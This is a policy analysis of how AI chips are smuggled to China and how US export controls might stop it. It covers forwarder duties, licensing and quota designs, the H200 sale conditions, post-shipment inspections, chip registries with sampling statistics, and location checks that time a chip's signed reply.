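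Air cargo screening is closer to the proposed waybill. American law has required screening of all cargo on passenger flights since August 2010. The Transportation Security Administration lets approved companies screen goods before they reach the airport, provided the companies keep the goods secure and document each handover. GAO found in 2010 that the agency relied on industry-reported screening figures that it had not verified. BIS would face the same difficulty in verifying monthly reports from carriers. Screeners also look mainly for explosives, so a crate of servers with a false destination can pass even when they do their job correctly.

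### What forwarders must already do

Freight forwarders in the United States already have many of the duties that the CSIS scheme would formalise. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Freight forwarder guidance and best practices*, a forwarder needs written authorisation to file the government's electronic export record for a seller. It must also obtain the product's export classification and find out whether the shipment has a licence, qualifies for an exception or needs neither. It must resolve any differences between the invoice and the shipping instructions, and correct the filing if the details later change.

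A forwarder must also keep records and look for warning signs, such as a shipment arranged by a third-country company that has no apparent connection to the deal. The general prohibitions in the export regulations forbid the forwarder to handle goods when it knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

BIS recommends checking every known party against the government's lists, but only as a best practice. Harithas proposes that forwarders report every consignment that arrives late, which BIS does not ask them to do. The BIS guidance also defines a forwarder as a person in the United States, so it does not cover a forwarder in Malaysia who arranges the next leg, although American law still applies to the reexport.

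When a licence exists, the forwarder must make sure the shipment matches it. Until recently this check was little help with servers bound for Singapore or Malaysia, because most of them needed no licence. The November 2026 BIS rule requires licences on many of these routes, except when the recipient belongs to an exempt American company.

Another weakness is that the buyer may employ the forwarder. In what BIS calls a routed export, the foreign buyer arranges the transport and authorises an American agent to file the export record. The seller normally remains responsible for deciding whether the goods need a licence. But if the buyer accepts that responsibility in writing, its agent legally becomes the exporter and must then vet the buyer that pays it.

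The CSIS scheme would leave this conflict of interest in place, because the buyer would still choose the carrier, though only from approved companies. BIS could instead let the seller choose, or require the carrier to report to the seller as well as the buyer.

Small forwarders may struggle even with basic checks. Mr. Sanctions' *Pegasus Worldwide Logistics Settles with OFAC for $175,015* (2026) describes a Californian forwarder with about a dozen employees. The company had told its staff to check names, addresses and other details against the Treasury's sanctions list, yet it arranged transport for a machine from a sanctioned Chinese supplier without recognising the supplier. The case did not involve chips, but it shows that telling staff to screen customers achieves little if nobody does it properly.

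### The Apex Logistics investigation

On 27 August 2026, Bloomberg reported that the American government was investigating Apex Logistics, a large forwarder, over its suspected role in supplying AI chips to China. *Chip-Schmuggel* (2026), a German news report based on Bloomberg's, identifies BIS as the investigating agency. Liang (2026) writes in *S’pore-based Apex Logistics ‘fully cooperating’ in US probe* that the case could lead to the first action against a transport company over the illegal chip trade.

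The suspected route ran from Taiwan to the United States, to an Asian country outside China, to Hong Kong, and then by road into mainland China. Investigators are focusing on the leg from the United States to Southeast Asia. Supermicro assembled the servers, according to Bloomberg's sources, but had no direct business relationship with Apex, which worked for the buyers.

bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai news site, gives the number of suspect shipments as 47. Apex told Bloomberg that American officials were interested in "a small number of shipments" from 2024, which may have contained equipment that ended up in prohibited places. It said it was cooperating fully. Its Swiss owner, Kuehne+Nagel, called this an isolated matter within a wider government investigation and said the authorities had not contacted Kuehne+Nagel itself.

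By early December, no charge or penalty against Apex had become public. The investigation does not establish that Apex knew where the servers were going, and smugglers could have deceived Apex as easily as they could deceive a server maker.

Apex would probably have met several of the CSIS criteria. It started in Shanghai in 2001, so it had far more than five years of experience. By 2024, Kuehne+Nagel owned a majority of it. According to Apex's website, it was the leading airfreight forwarder in China in 2025. Its size and experience would not have kept it off the list, though approval might have required better training or closer attention to routes.

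A single waybill covering the servers' whole route from Taiwan could have helped, because anyone who read it would have had reason to ask why the servers crossed the Pacific twice. If each sale or leg had its own waybill, an official in Singapore might have seen only an ordinary delivery from the United States. Each new waybill should therefore include the identifiers of the earlier ones.

### Forgery, collusion and privacy

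Digital authentication would make a false waybill harder to use, because a customs officer could check it against a central record. A forger would have to break into the record system, steal someone's access to it or obtain a genuine waybill. The last may be the easiest, since a front company gets a genuine waybill with every order.

Authentication also verifies only the waybill, not the contents of the crate. A smuggler could attach a genuine waybill to a crate of dummy servers and send the real ones separately as computer parts, without a waybill. An officer would notice that the waybill was missing only after finding AI chips in the second crate. Harithas does not include serial numbers among the details on the waybill. If BIS added each server's serial number, officers who opened a crate could at least check its contents against the waybill.

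Customs signatures have a similar limit, because a bribed officer can add a real signature to a false statement and the system will accept it. But the signature records who approved the consignment, so investigators who later find the servers in China know whom to question.

The monthly reports are most vulnerable to collusion by the carrier, because staff who helped to reroute a consignment would have a strong reason to record a normal delivery. Prosecutors allege this kind of collusion in Operation Gatekeeper. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that Gong and Yuan allegedly conspired independently with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company. According to the US Department of Justice, Yuan also agreed to direct the handling and storage of another shipment of NVIDIA chips on the company's behalf.

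BIS would therefore need evidence that the forwarder does not control. A forwarder often books space with a separate airline or shipping line, whose records show where the crate was unloaded. If the forwarder reports a delivery in Kuala Lumpur but the airline's records show the crate was unloaded in Hong Kong, BIS can detect a lie that it would have missed from the monthly report alone. This comparison does not help when the same criminals receive the goods in Kuala Lumpur and book a second flight, describing the goods as something else.

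Harithas chose a waybill over a registry of individual chips partly because of privacy. When Intel gave each Pentium III processor a unique serial number in 1999, public backlash led the company to release a tool for disabling the number and to drop it from later models. A waybill tracks a consignment only in transit, so it reveals less about how the owner uses the chips.

The comparison with the Pentium III is weaker for AI servers, because companies and institutions buy most of them, while many Pentium III chips went into home computers. Commercial secrecy is a bigger concern, because a waybill shows who is buying how many servers, and customs officers in several countries could read it. BIS could limit this exposure by letting officers see the goods and the route while keeping the price and other commercial details for itself. But hiding more details would make it harder for officers to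 recognise an implausible order.

Harithas expects some determined smugglers to evade his scheme by forging or altering waybills, and others by using private couriers. He also expects shell companies to keep passing their sellers' checks. He calls export controls "an inherently leaky instrument" and aims to make evasion harder at the points governments can realistically reach.

The scheme could do that for consignments that disappear before delivery. One of Harithas's hypothetical smugglers reports his cargo lost at sea, leaves it just below the surface and sends divers to collect it. Under the scheme, BIS would learn of the loss in the next monthly report and could ask the seller, carrier and buyer about it. But the company behind the $120 million order sent its chips on from Malaysia only after delivery. If an approved carrier had delivered them with a genuine waybill, the delivery would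 have matched the sale.

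## Licensing buyers and destinations before a sale

A waybill can show that chips reached the buyer named on the order, but not whether the seller should have dealt with that buyer. A government can decide that before the sale. It can rule on every sale, approve a buyer for many sales at once, limit how many chips a country may receive, or ask sellers for advance notice and step in when something looks wrong.

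### Approving a sale or a buyer

Requiring a licence for each sale gives officials the most control. The exporter describes the chips, the buyer and the purpose, and ships nothing until the agencies agree. Officials need to know who really owns the buyer and what it will do with the chips, and they have to check again for each new order. Even then, they judge only the buyer's present situation, and an honest data centre can take on a new tenant or owner a month after its servers arrive.

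Under the validated end-user programme, BIS examines a buyer once, at length, and sellers can then supply it without a licence for each shipment. The programme dates from 2007 and at first served mainly factories in China. In October 2024 BIS opened it to data centres outside China and the other countries under an American arms embargo. An operator had to disclose its owners, its current and prospective customers, and its physical and computer security. It also had to file regular reports and let American officials inspect the site. The End-User Review Committee decided on applications.

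The customer list matters most, because a data centre sells computing power and its tenants are the real users of the chips. But the operator writes the list, and tenants change. Wrongly approving a validated end user also does more damage than wrongly granting a licence, because a licence covers one sale, while a validated end user can keep buying until BIS withdraws its status. Megaspeed had premises and placed very large orders, so it might have looked like a good candidate. BIS does sometimes withdraw the status, as in December 2024, when it removed companies from the programme on the same day that it added others to the Entity List.

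### Quotas under the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 combined licences and validated end users with a quota. BIS sorted countries into three groups. Buyers in eighteen close US partners could buy almost freely, while those in China and other embargoed countries could expect refusal. Buyers in all other countries needed a licence, and each of those countries had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027.

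NVIDIA's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit calculations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 times 8, or 15,832. Dividing the TPP limit for each country in the middle group by that figure shows that each could receive about 50,000 H100s.

Validated end users could exceed the national allowance. A company from the United States or a partner country could apply for "universal" status, which covered its data centres in most of the world. In return, it had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. With 100,000 identical chips, it could place up to 7,000 in Malaysia. Other companies could apply for "national" status, which covered one country at a time and had its own ceiling.

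A quota limits how many chips smugglers can divert from a country, even if officials cannot tell which buyers are lying. If smugglers had diverted one country's entire allowance, they would have obtained about 50,000 chips over three years, compared with the CNAS median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone. Officials must still judge how many chips a country can legitimately use, and lawful buyers may find that others have already used up the allowance.

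Nobody knows how well the quotas would have worked, because BIS never enforced them. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 for the rest, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster describes earlier protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

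### Small orders and shell companies

The AI Diffusion Rule included a licence exception for small orders so that BIS would not have to review every purchase of a few servers by a university. A firm in the middle group of countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. These chips did not count against the national allowance.

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, predicts that this exception would be the weakest link in the system. At Burga's prices, 1,700 H100s cost $42.5 million, which is a large amount to call a small order. The limit applied to each firm, and nothing limited the number of firms in a country. Smugglers can register a shell company online within hours or days for as little as a few thousand dollars. Thirty shell companies,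 each buying its full 1,700 chips, could have received more than the country's whole allowance.

Burga would cut the limit to 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, for firms in countries where diversion is a particular worry. Firms there could still buy up to the old limit if the chips had approved security features. The table shows how many shell companies a network would need under each limit.

| Chips wanted | Firms needed at 1,700 each | Firms needed at 200 each |
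|---|---|---|
| 2,400 (the $120 million order of H100s) | 2 | 12 |
| 50,000 (one country's allowance) | 30 | 250 |
| 140,000 (CNAS median for 2024) | 83 | 700 |

The lower limit adds little to the cost of each chip. If each company costs $5,000 to set up, a network that wants 140,000 chips spends about $3 per chip on registration at the old limit and $25 at the new one. Neither amount would discourage anyone when a chip costs $25,000.

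The lower limit exposes the network more, because its organisers need directors, addresses and bank accounts for 700 companies and are likely to reuse some of these details. They also have to find sellers for 700 orders. But someone has to see the orders together to notice the pattern. A seller that supplies three of the companies may notice nothing odd, and BIS receives no applications for sales that need no licence. The old exception did require a report on single shipments above 200 H100s, but a firm could have split its yearly 1,700 into nine shipments below that number. If BIS adopted the lower limit, it would need reports on the smaller orders too.

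The lower limit seems tolerable for lawful buyers. Two hundred H100s fill 25 servers, more than most university departments or start-ups would buy in a year.

### Notice before shipment

Advance notification, which CNAS has proposed for AI chips, would let BIS see many orders at once. In the simplest version, a seller tells BIS what it plans to ship and to whom, waits a set period, and ships unless BIS objects.

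This requires officials to know less about each buyer than a licence does, but it lets them compare buyers. A front company that orders 300 servers from each of four sellers looks like a medium-sized customer to each of them, and only BIS can see that it has ordered 1,200. Notices about Megaspeed would have shown its purchases growing long before BIS asked NVIDIA for its sales records.

Licences and notices differ most when officials have no time to read the file, because a seller can go ahead without a reply to a notice but must wait for a licence. Notification therefore burdens honest traders less, but it also gives less protection if the agency is short of staff.

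BIS tried something similar in 2023, when it created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. Under it, exporters of certain less sensitive chips to China and other embargoed countries had to give BIS 25 days' notice. Burga writes that giving notice of each shipment has proved cumbersome for BIS and industry. Notifying BIS of each new buyer and then reporting regular totals would take less work and still show when a customer's orders suddenly grew.

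### What survives of the four designs

By December 2026 the United States had returned mainly to licences for individual sales.

| Design | Version | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for each sale | China and other restricted countries, five countries with a high risk of diversion, and Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere | In force |
| Validated end user | Data-centre programme of 2024 | Probably still available |
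| Validated end user | Universal and national versions of 2025 | Almost certainly gone |
| Quota | National allowances in the AI Diffusion Rule | Rescinded, never enforced |
| Small-order exception | 1,700 H100s per firm per year | Almost certainly gone |
| Advance notification | CNAS proposal | Proposal only |

Some of these entries are inferences. In November 2026 BIS rescinded the worldwide licence requirement and the other changes that the AI Diffusion Rule had made. The 2024 programme for data centres came before that rule, so it should still be in force. The small-order exception was introduced by the rule, so it was probably removed. Morrison Foerster report that BIS removed "a number of license exceptions" but kept both an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. If the small-order exception were still in force, a shell company in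 Malaysia could receive 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and the new controls on Malaysia would make little sense.

### H200 sales to China

The most detailed conditions now in force apply to lawful sales to China. Under its January 2026 policy, BIS considers an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States first. A direct shipment from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial.

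The exporter must certify or show that:

- American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and the sale will not take foundry capacity away from them
- China and Macau will receive no more than half as much of the product, measured in total TPP, as customers in the United States have received
- no military user or company on the Entity List is a party to the sale or will get remote access to the chips
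- the buyer has procedures for checking its own customers, and guards the site
- BIS has a list of the intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places
- an American laboratory with no stake in the sale has tested a sample from each shipment.

A buyer that rents out computing power also may not pass models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

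Some of these conditions are much easier to verify than others. An independent laboratory can measure a chip, and BIS can compare an exporter's sales to China with its sales at home, since both appear in the exporter's accounts. The conditions on diversion depend largely on what the buyer says about itself, because the exporter forwards the buyer's own description of its customer checks. BIS promises to confirm the certifications routinely by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but does not commit to visiting the buyer.

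BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year under the policy and estimated that the added paperwork would take 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application. That may be enough time to fill in a form, but finding out who controls a Chinese company takes much longer, and some of the work has to be done in China.

Few chips reached China in the first half of 2026. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Beijing was also deciding which imports to allow, and in August it approved the first deliveries, to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. He writes that American licences are understood to allow each company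 up to 100,000 chips. That is more than two thirds of the CNAS median estimate for chips smuggled into China in 2024, so a mistaken approval could matter as much as a large smuggling ring.

James adds that most of each allowance must stay outside the mainland. This is hard to reconcile with the January policy, which presumes denial when a Chinese company wants the chips for a site outside China. The chips may be meant for Hong Kong, which American export rules treat as part of China, or the agencies may have made exceptions.

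### The company at the empty address

In November 2026 several news outlets reported that the Commerce Department had cleared a Chinese company with an empty office to receive H200s. The reports were all based on one investigation by *The New York Times*. *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (The Business Times, 2026) reprints the English text, and *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026) is a translation that a Turkish newspaper published under the reporters' names.

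The company, New Matrix, was 17 months old. Its listed address was a building in a new industrial park on the edge of Beijing, where the reporters found an unfinished interior. The building's directory did not list New Matrix, and two people at the nearby management office had no record of it. According to corporate records, its owners had ties to a Chinese private equity fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts who had studied the records thought New Matrix might be a front for companies associated with the fund.

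Later reports changed some of these details. The original says that the government approved New Matrix to assemble H200s into servers, a role in which it might handle chips meant for other companies. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* instead describes two companies with empty offices as approved purchasers. The Taiwanese report *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026) names the fund as Wise Road and adds that the *Times* wrote about another approved company, Maginfra, in September. 彭 also notes that the idea of a front company comes from the analysts and that no government has confirmed it.

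The investigation does not establish that anyone diverted a chip. New Matrix may work from another building, and it may not have received any H200s yet. But its address was the easiest thing in the application to check. If the *Times* is right, New Matrix passed a national security review with less to show an inspector than the people behind the $120 million order for H100s, who rented space in a Malaysian data centre in case somebody came to look.

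The agencies may have granted the licence despite the ties to the fund because of how the rules treat ownership. The exporter has to certify that no company on the Entity List is a party to the sale. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, New Matrix could meet that requirement even if the fund held a large stake, though no such stake has been reported. The agencies could still have refused the licence, since a case-by-case review lets them consider more than the list.

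Haste is another possible explanation. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Nobody has publicly connected this pressure with New Matrix. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, told the *Times* that she doubted whether Commerce or NVIDIA was doing enough to make sure buyers followed the licence terms.

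### Chinese-owned companies abroad

A Chinese company can also order chips through a subsidiary in another country. Such orders have required a licence since November 2023. For the more powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into a new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS then announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, exporters had reason to wonder whether the part about Chinese subsidiaries had lapsed too.

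BIS answered more than a year later, on 31 May 2026, that it had not. Until then, a seller that had shipped without a license could at least argue that it had misread the rules.

The guidance did little about chips already delivered. BIS told genuine data-centre operators that they need not stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice", so a Chinese-owned data centre that had filled its halls with chips during the year when the rules were in doubt could keep using them.

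Under the January policy and the guidance, a company in Beijing that wants H200s gets a case-by-case review, while its subsidiary in Singapore faces a presumption of denial for the same chips. This difference is odd but defensible, because the January conditions give officials a laboratory report and a list of users for each sale to China. The difference also gives a Chinese company more reason to hide its ownership when it buys abroad.

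### Five countries and rented chips

A Chinese company can rent chips instead of owning them directly or through a subsidiary, and for years the export rules allowed this. BIS concluded in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could lawfully rent H100s to a company in Shanghai that could not have imported them.

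The November 2026 rule narrows that opening. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS has to administer it. The licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese-headquartered companies starts above 12 million TPP, and the agencies review these applications case by case.

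Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 757 H100s stay under the limit and 758 exceed it. That is about 95 servers with eight chips each, or $30 million worth of chips at the CSIS price. It takes 2,404 of NVIDIA's older A100s to exceed the limit, but only 334 of its newer B200s.

A data centre that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company is therefore well over the limit, while one that rents out 700 is under it. An operator cannot avoid the limit just by splitting the chips between two buildings, because BIS adds together data centres that share resources and work as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster. However, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators, for a total of 3,500. Training one large model on them would be difficult because the chips would have to exchange data constantly, but running many copies of a finished model would be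 much easier.

BIS also closed a common way around American export controls. Foreign products with only a small share of American content are often exempt, but the exemption does not apply here if anyone in the supply chain knows of the forbidden use.

"Commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a customer, are exempt because BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption helps large online retailers and social media companies, but it requires someone to know what the chips are being used for. Servers that rank videos can be switched to training a language model, and neither the seller nor BIS would see the change from outside.

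Operators that already supplied Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of such past arrangements contestable. BIS is taking comments until 19 January, and the threshold may change.

The same rule requires licences for five countries because of the risk of diversion: Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The Commerce Secretary can add others. Burga had named all of these except Brazil as places for his lower small-order limit, along with India and the Philippines, which BIS left out.

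The exemption for American-owned companies in the five countries spares American cloud companies many license applications, though the exporter must still report the sale. It also relies on American ownership as a sign that a buyer is safe, which the cases so far give some reason to doubt. Hao Global, for example, was a Houston company. A smuggler with an American company could set up a subsidiary in Malaysia and try to claim the exemption. BIS would then have to rely mainly on the exporter's report to catch the smuggler, as it would under a notification scheme.

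### The known cases under the new licence rules

Most of the known schemes used a false story that made a licence seem unnecessary. The table applies the rules to each story as the buyer told it and shows whether it would still work.

| Case | What the buyer claimed | Licence needed then | Licence needed since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu | Chips for an AI company in Thailand | No | Yes |
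| Gong (alleged) | Customers in the United States, or in countries that needed no licence | No | Only if the claimed country is one of the five |
| The $120 million order | A genuine Malaysian company | No | Yes |
| Megaspeed | A Singapore company without a Chinese parent | No | Yes |

The new rule would have helped most with Megaspeed. BIS would have had to approve the sales before delivery, so it would have seen the orders accumulate and could have stopped them while it investigated. Without it, NVIDIA could continue selling until it had reason to suspect its customer. Gioino (2026) reports in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* that Huang conceded, after 11 hours of questioning by Congress, that some NVIDIA chips had ended up in China. He said in defence that the company had not known, and a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what officials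 told the company. With a licence requirement, much less would depend on what NVIDIA knew, because investigators could compare the application with the facts, and a false statement in it could itself support a charge.

The $120 million order would have been harder for licensing to stop, because the shell company would have looked like a plausible business on its application. To refuse it, BIS would have needed intelligence about the real owner, or an inspector who asked why a new company with no customers wanted 2,400 H100s. The approval of New Matrix suggests that applications do not always get that much attention.

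Requiring licences for more foreign countries gives smugglers more reason to invent an American buyer. Lenovo was told that Hsu's chips were for Thailand, and would now have good reason to ask for the licence. But Hsu, who was already willing to falsify the export papers, could have named a customer in Texas instead, and Lenovo could then have sold him the chips without one.

A licence requirement also does not stop smugglers from using a country. C4ADS traced small-shipment routes involving Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Sales to Vietnam had required a licence since November 2023, while sales to India and Malaysia generally had not. Some of the Vietnamese shipments may have come before that date, but the requirement clearly did not deter all smugglers from the route. Sales to Malaysia now require a licence too. In India, a company with no Chinese parent can still buy H100s without a licence,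 unless the seller knows of a forbidden use.

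## Checking where chips are after delivery

In a licence application, a buyer says what it will do with its chips, but it can resell or move them after delivery, when the digital waybill no longer covers them. The shell company behind the $120 million order for H100s kept its chips in Malaysia for some weeks before sending them to China. An inspector who came on the day they arrived might have found nothing wrong. Detecting the shipment to China would have required a later inspection or chips that reported their location.

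### How BIS checks a delivery

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls an end-use check made after delivery a post-shipment verification. In fiscal year 2025 it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. That total covers all kinds of controlled goods, not just AI chips.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined controls on Russia and Belarus, describes the procedure. A BIS specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky deliveries. After getting approval for a check, the specialist notifies the host government, the company or both. An export control officer then visits the site, looks for the goods, collects evidence and recommends one of three ratings:

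- "Favorable" means that the buyer is using the goods as the licence and the rules require.
- "Unfavorable" means that the officer found signs of a violation, such as goods that had gone to someone else. BIS should then put the buyer on an internal watch list and open an investigative lead.
- "Unverified" means that the officer could not finish the check, for example because nobody could find the company. BIS should then put the buyer on the watch list and propose it for the Unverified List.

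The notice is a weakness, because a buyer who knows that an officer is coming has time to borrow servers or build dummies.

Of 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. The 80 percent favourable rate can't be generalised to all buyers, because specialists chose the cases and did so inconsistently. One looked at transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. None formally assessed where the risk was greatest.

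Few people carry out these visits. Export control officers did about 88 percent of the checks in fiscal year 2025. Axios (2025) reported 12 officers that June, while the findings of a House bill reproduced by congress.wiki give 11. Twelve officers would each have done about 135 checks that year, often in several countries. BIS had 25 enforcement officials abroad in 2026, but these may include other staff, so the number of officers has not necessarily doubled. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June proposed a minimum of 30 officers.

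Some checks are never made, and others stay open past their deadlines. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reviewed 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong from fiscal years 2020 to 2024. That is about one for every 14,600 exports, though most exports are not sensitive enough to need a visit. The auditors found 99 cases still open. In 23 of these, involving goods worth $1.75 million, nobody had made the check. BIS had left the other 76 open past its deadlines, half of them for more than a year. In 13 cases it had not put buyers with bad results on the watch list, so a later licence application from them might have passed without extra scrutiny.

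BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. Their computer system cannot flag overdue checks, so supervisors had to open each record to find them. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations and has since added the missing buyers to the watch list, opened investigations, or both. BIS was also not using the results of finished checks, so more officers would not have solved the problem.

### A register of chips

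An officer who visits a data centre also has to know which chips should be there. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Grunewald and Aird (2023) explain why a simple visit might find nothing wrong. In their model, a cloud company run by smugglers sends 80 percent of its chips to China and rents out the rest, so the officer sees a working data centre with real customers.

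With a registry, such a company would have to account for the other 80 percent. Grunewald and Aird propose that exporters report each sale of high-performance chips, or of computers containing them, and that BIS keep a central record of who owns them outside the United States. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) develops the same idea into an inspection programme. Its registry would list each chip's identification number and owner, and need an update whenever someone resold, lost or destroyed a chip.

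The seller has the best reason to report a resale, because BIS will expect the seller to produce the chip until the registry lists a new owner. But a smuggler could report a sale to a shell company and close the company later. BIS could reduce this risk by keeping the seller responsible until the buyer has confirmed the purchase and BIS has checked the buyer. In its 2025 report, CNAS proposed that owners notify BIS of reexports and changes of ownership as well as first exports.

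A company could also evade these checks by falsely reporting chips as broken. CNAS estimates that about 5 percent of A100s in heavy use fail each year, so a company with 100,000 chips could plausibly report 5,000 failures a year and sell some of the "failed" chips in China. BIS could close this gap by asking for the broken chips, or at least for proof that the maker had received them.

The registry would also miss any chip that never officially left the United States. A straw buyer who claims to have a customer in Texas creates no export record, so BIS would not know to look for the chip. To cover schemes like the one alleged against Gong, the registry would have to include domestic sales.

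Under the CNAS plan, BIS would pick chips at random from the registry every two weeks and tell their owners to present them at short notice. Inspectors would read each chip's number with a plug-in scanner, compare it with the registry and use a high-resolution camera to look for tampering. If an owner could not produce a chip, BIS could investigate the current and previous owners, visit the site, or temporarily bar the owner from buying more.

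### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors do not need to see every chip. Suppose that 10 percent of the chips in a registry are missing. If an inspector asks for one at random, there is a 90 percent chance that it is where it should be. The chance that two are both in place is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, and the chance that 22 are all in place is just under 10 percent. A sample of 22 therefore has about a 90 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. In general, if *m* is the share of chips that are missing and *n* is the number inspected, then

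chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*

The table gives the sample needed for two levels of confidence.

| Share missing | Chips to inspect for a 90% chance | Chips to inspect for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 7 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

The number of chips that inspectors need to check depends on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the total number of chips, as long as the sample is small compared with that total. For example, 22 inspections work as well for 500,000 chips as for 5,000.

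CNAS considered how to check whether smugglers had taken at least 10,000 chips, enough for a large AI cluster, from a stock of 1 million. Checking for a loss of that size, 1 percent of the stock, takes about 230 inspections, or 460 a year if BIS repeats the test every six months. If the stock were 10 million, 10,000 chips would be only 0.1 percent, and BIS would need about 4,600 inspections a year, two and a half times the number of end-use checks it made for all goods in 2025.

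The cost would grow much more slowly than the number of inspections, because most of the money would pay for about 33 staff and their offices. CNAS estimated in 2023 that 500 inspections a year would cost $10.9 million and 5,000 would cost $11.8 million. Even the larger sum is about a tenth of BIS's enforcement budget for 2026. The estimates assume that owners mail single chips to American trade offices for $50 each, but NVIDIA now sells many of its chips in racks, which cost more to ship.

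Finding one missing chip would add little to what the guilty pleas have already established. Checking a larger sample would be more informative because it could be used to estimate how many chips are missing. As a hypothetical example, if BIS looked for 1,000 chips from a stock of 10 million and could not find 14, the best estimate would be 140,000 missing chips, with a 95 percent range of roughly 80,000 to 230,000. That range is much narrower than the one CNAS gave for 2024.

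A nationwide or worldwide sample is less useful for catching a particular smuggler, since most owners would never receive a request. BIS would do better to sample each large buyer separately. The cloud company that Grunewald and Aird describe has sent away 80 percent of its chips, so a request to check two random chips would have a 96 percent chance of exposing it. If BIS checked 22 random chips from each of the 100 largest buyers, or 2,200 in total, it would have a 90 percent chance of catching any given buyer that was missing a tenth of its chips.

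### What can go wrong with an inspection

The formula assumes that inspectors choose chips at random from a complete registry, and that each choice is independent of the others. The second assumption can fail when inspectors check many chips at the same data centre. Suppose 100 data centres hold equal numbers of chips and one of them has sent its whole stock to China. Inspectors who pick 230 chips from the full registry have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If they save on travel by checking all 230 at ten sites, they have only a 10 percent chance of visiting the site with the missing chips.

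Posting the chips avoids this problem but gives the owner time to bring a smuggled chip back. CNAS relies on a deadline too short for a smuggler to retrieve one from China without being noticed. That may be optimistic, because a courier can fly from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in an afternoon with one chip in a suitcase. CNAS calls on-site inspection the "gold standard". An unannounced visit would be even better, but BIS needs the host government's cooperation to make one.

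Inspectors also have to recognise a substitute. If they detect only a share *d* of the substitutes they see, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *m* × *d*)^*n*. With 10 percent missing and half the substitutes detected, 45 inspections are needed instead of 22. If inspectors detect none, as allegedly happened with the dummy servers in the Supermicro-linked case, no number of inspections is enough. Counting boxes or looking at labels is therefore a very weak check. Reading the chip's number electronically is better, and the best test is one that only the genuine chip can pass, such as signing a message with a secret key stored inside it.

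CNAS would let BIS inspect trusted cloud companies less often and exempt purchases of eight chips or fewer, as long as such purchases remain a small part of the market. The exemption would spare many universities some trouble. But the average shipment that C4ADS found on its way to China was worth less than eight chips, so the exemption might also cover much of the small-lot trade.

### Timing a chip's reply

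A chip that can sign messages can also help to show where it is, without anyone visiting it. The method resembles the "ping" that engineers use to test a network connection:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

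The signature shows that the right chip answered, and the new number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance. The response time puts a limit on how far away the chip can be. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 km away.

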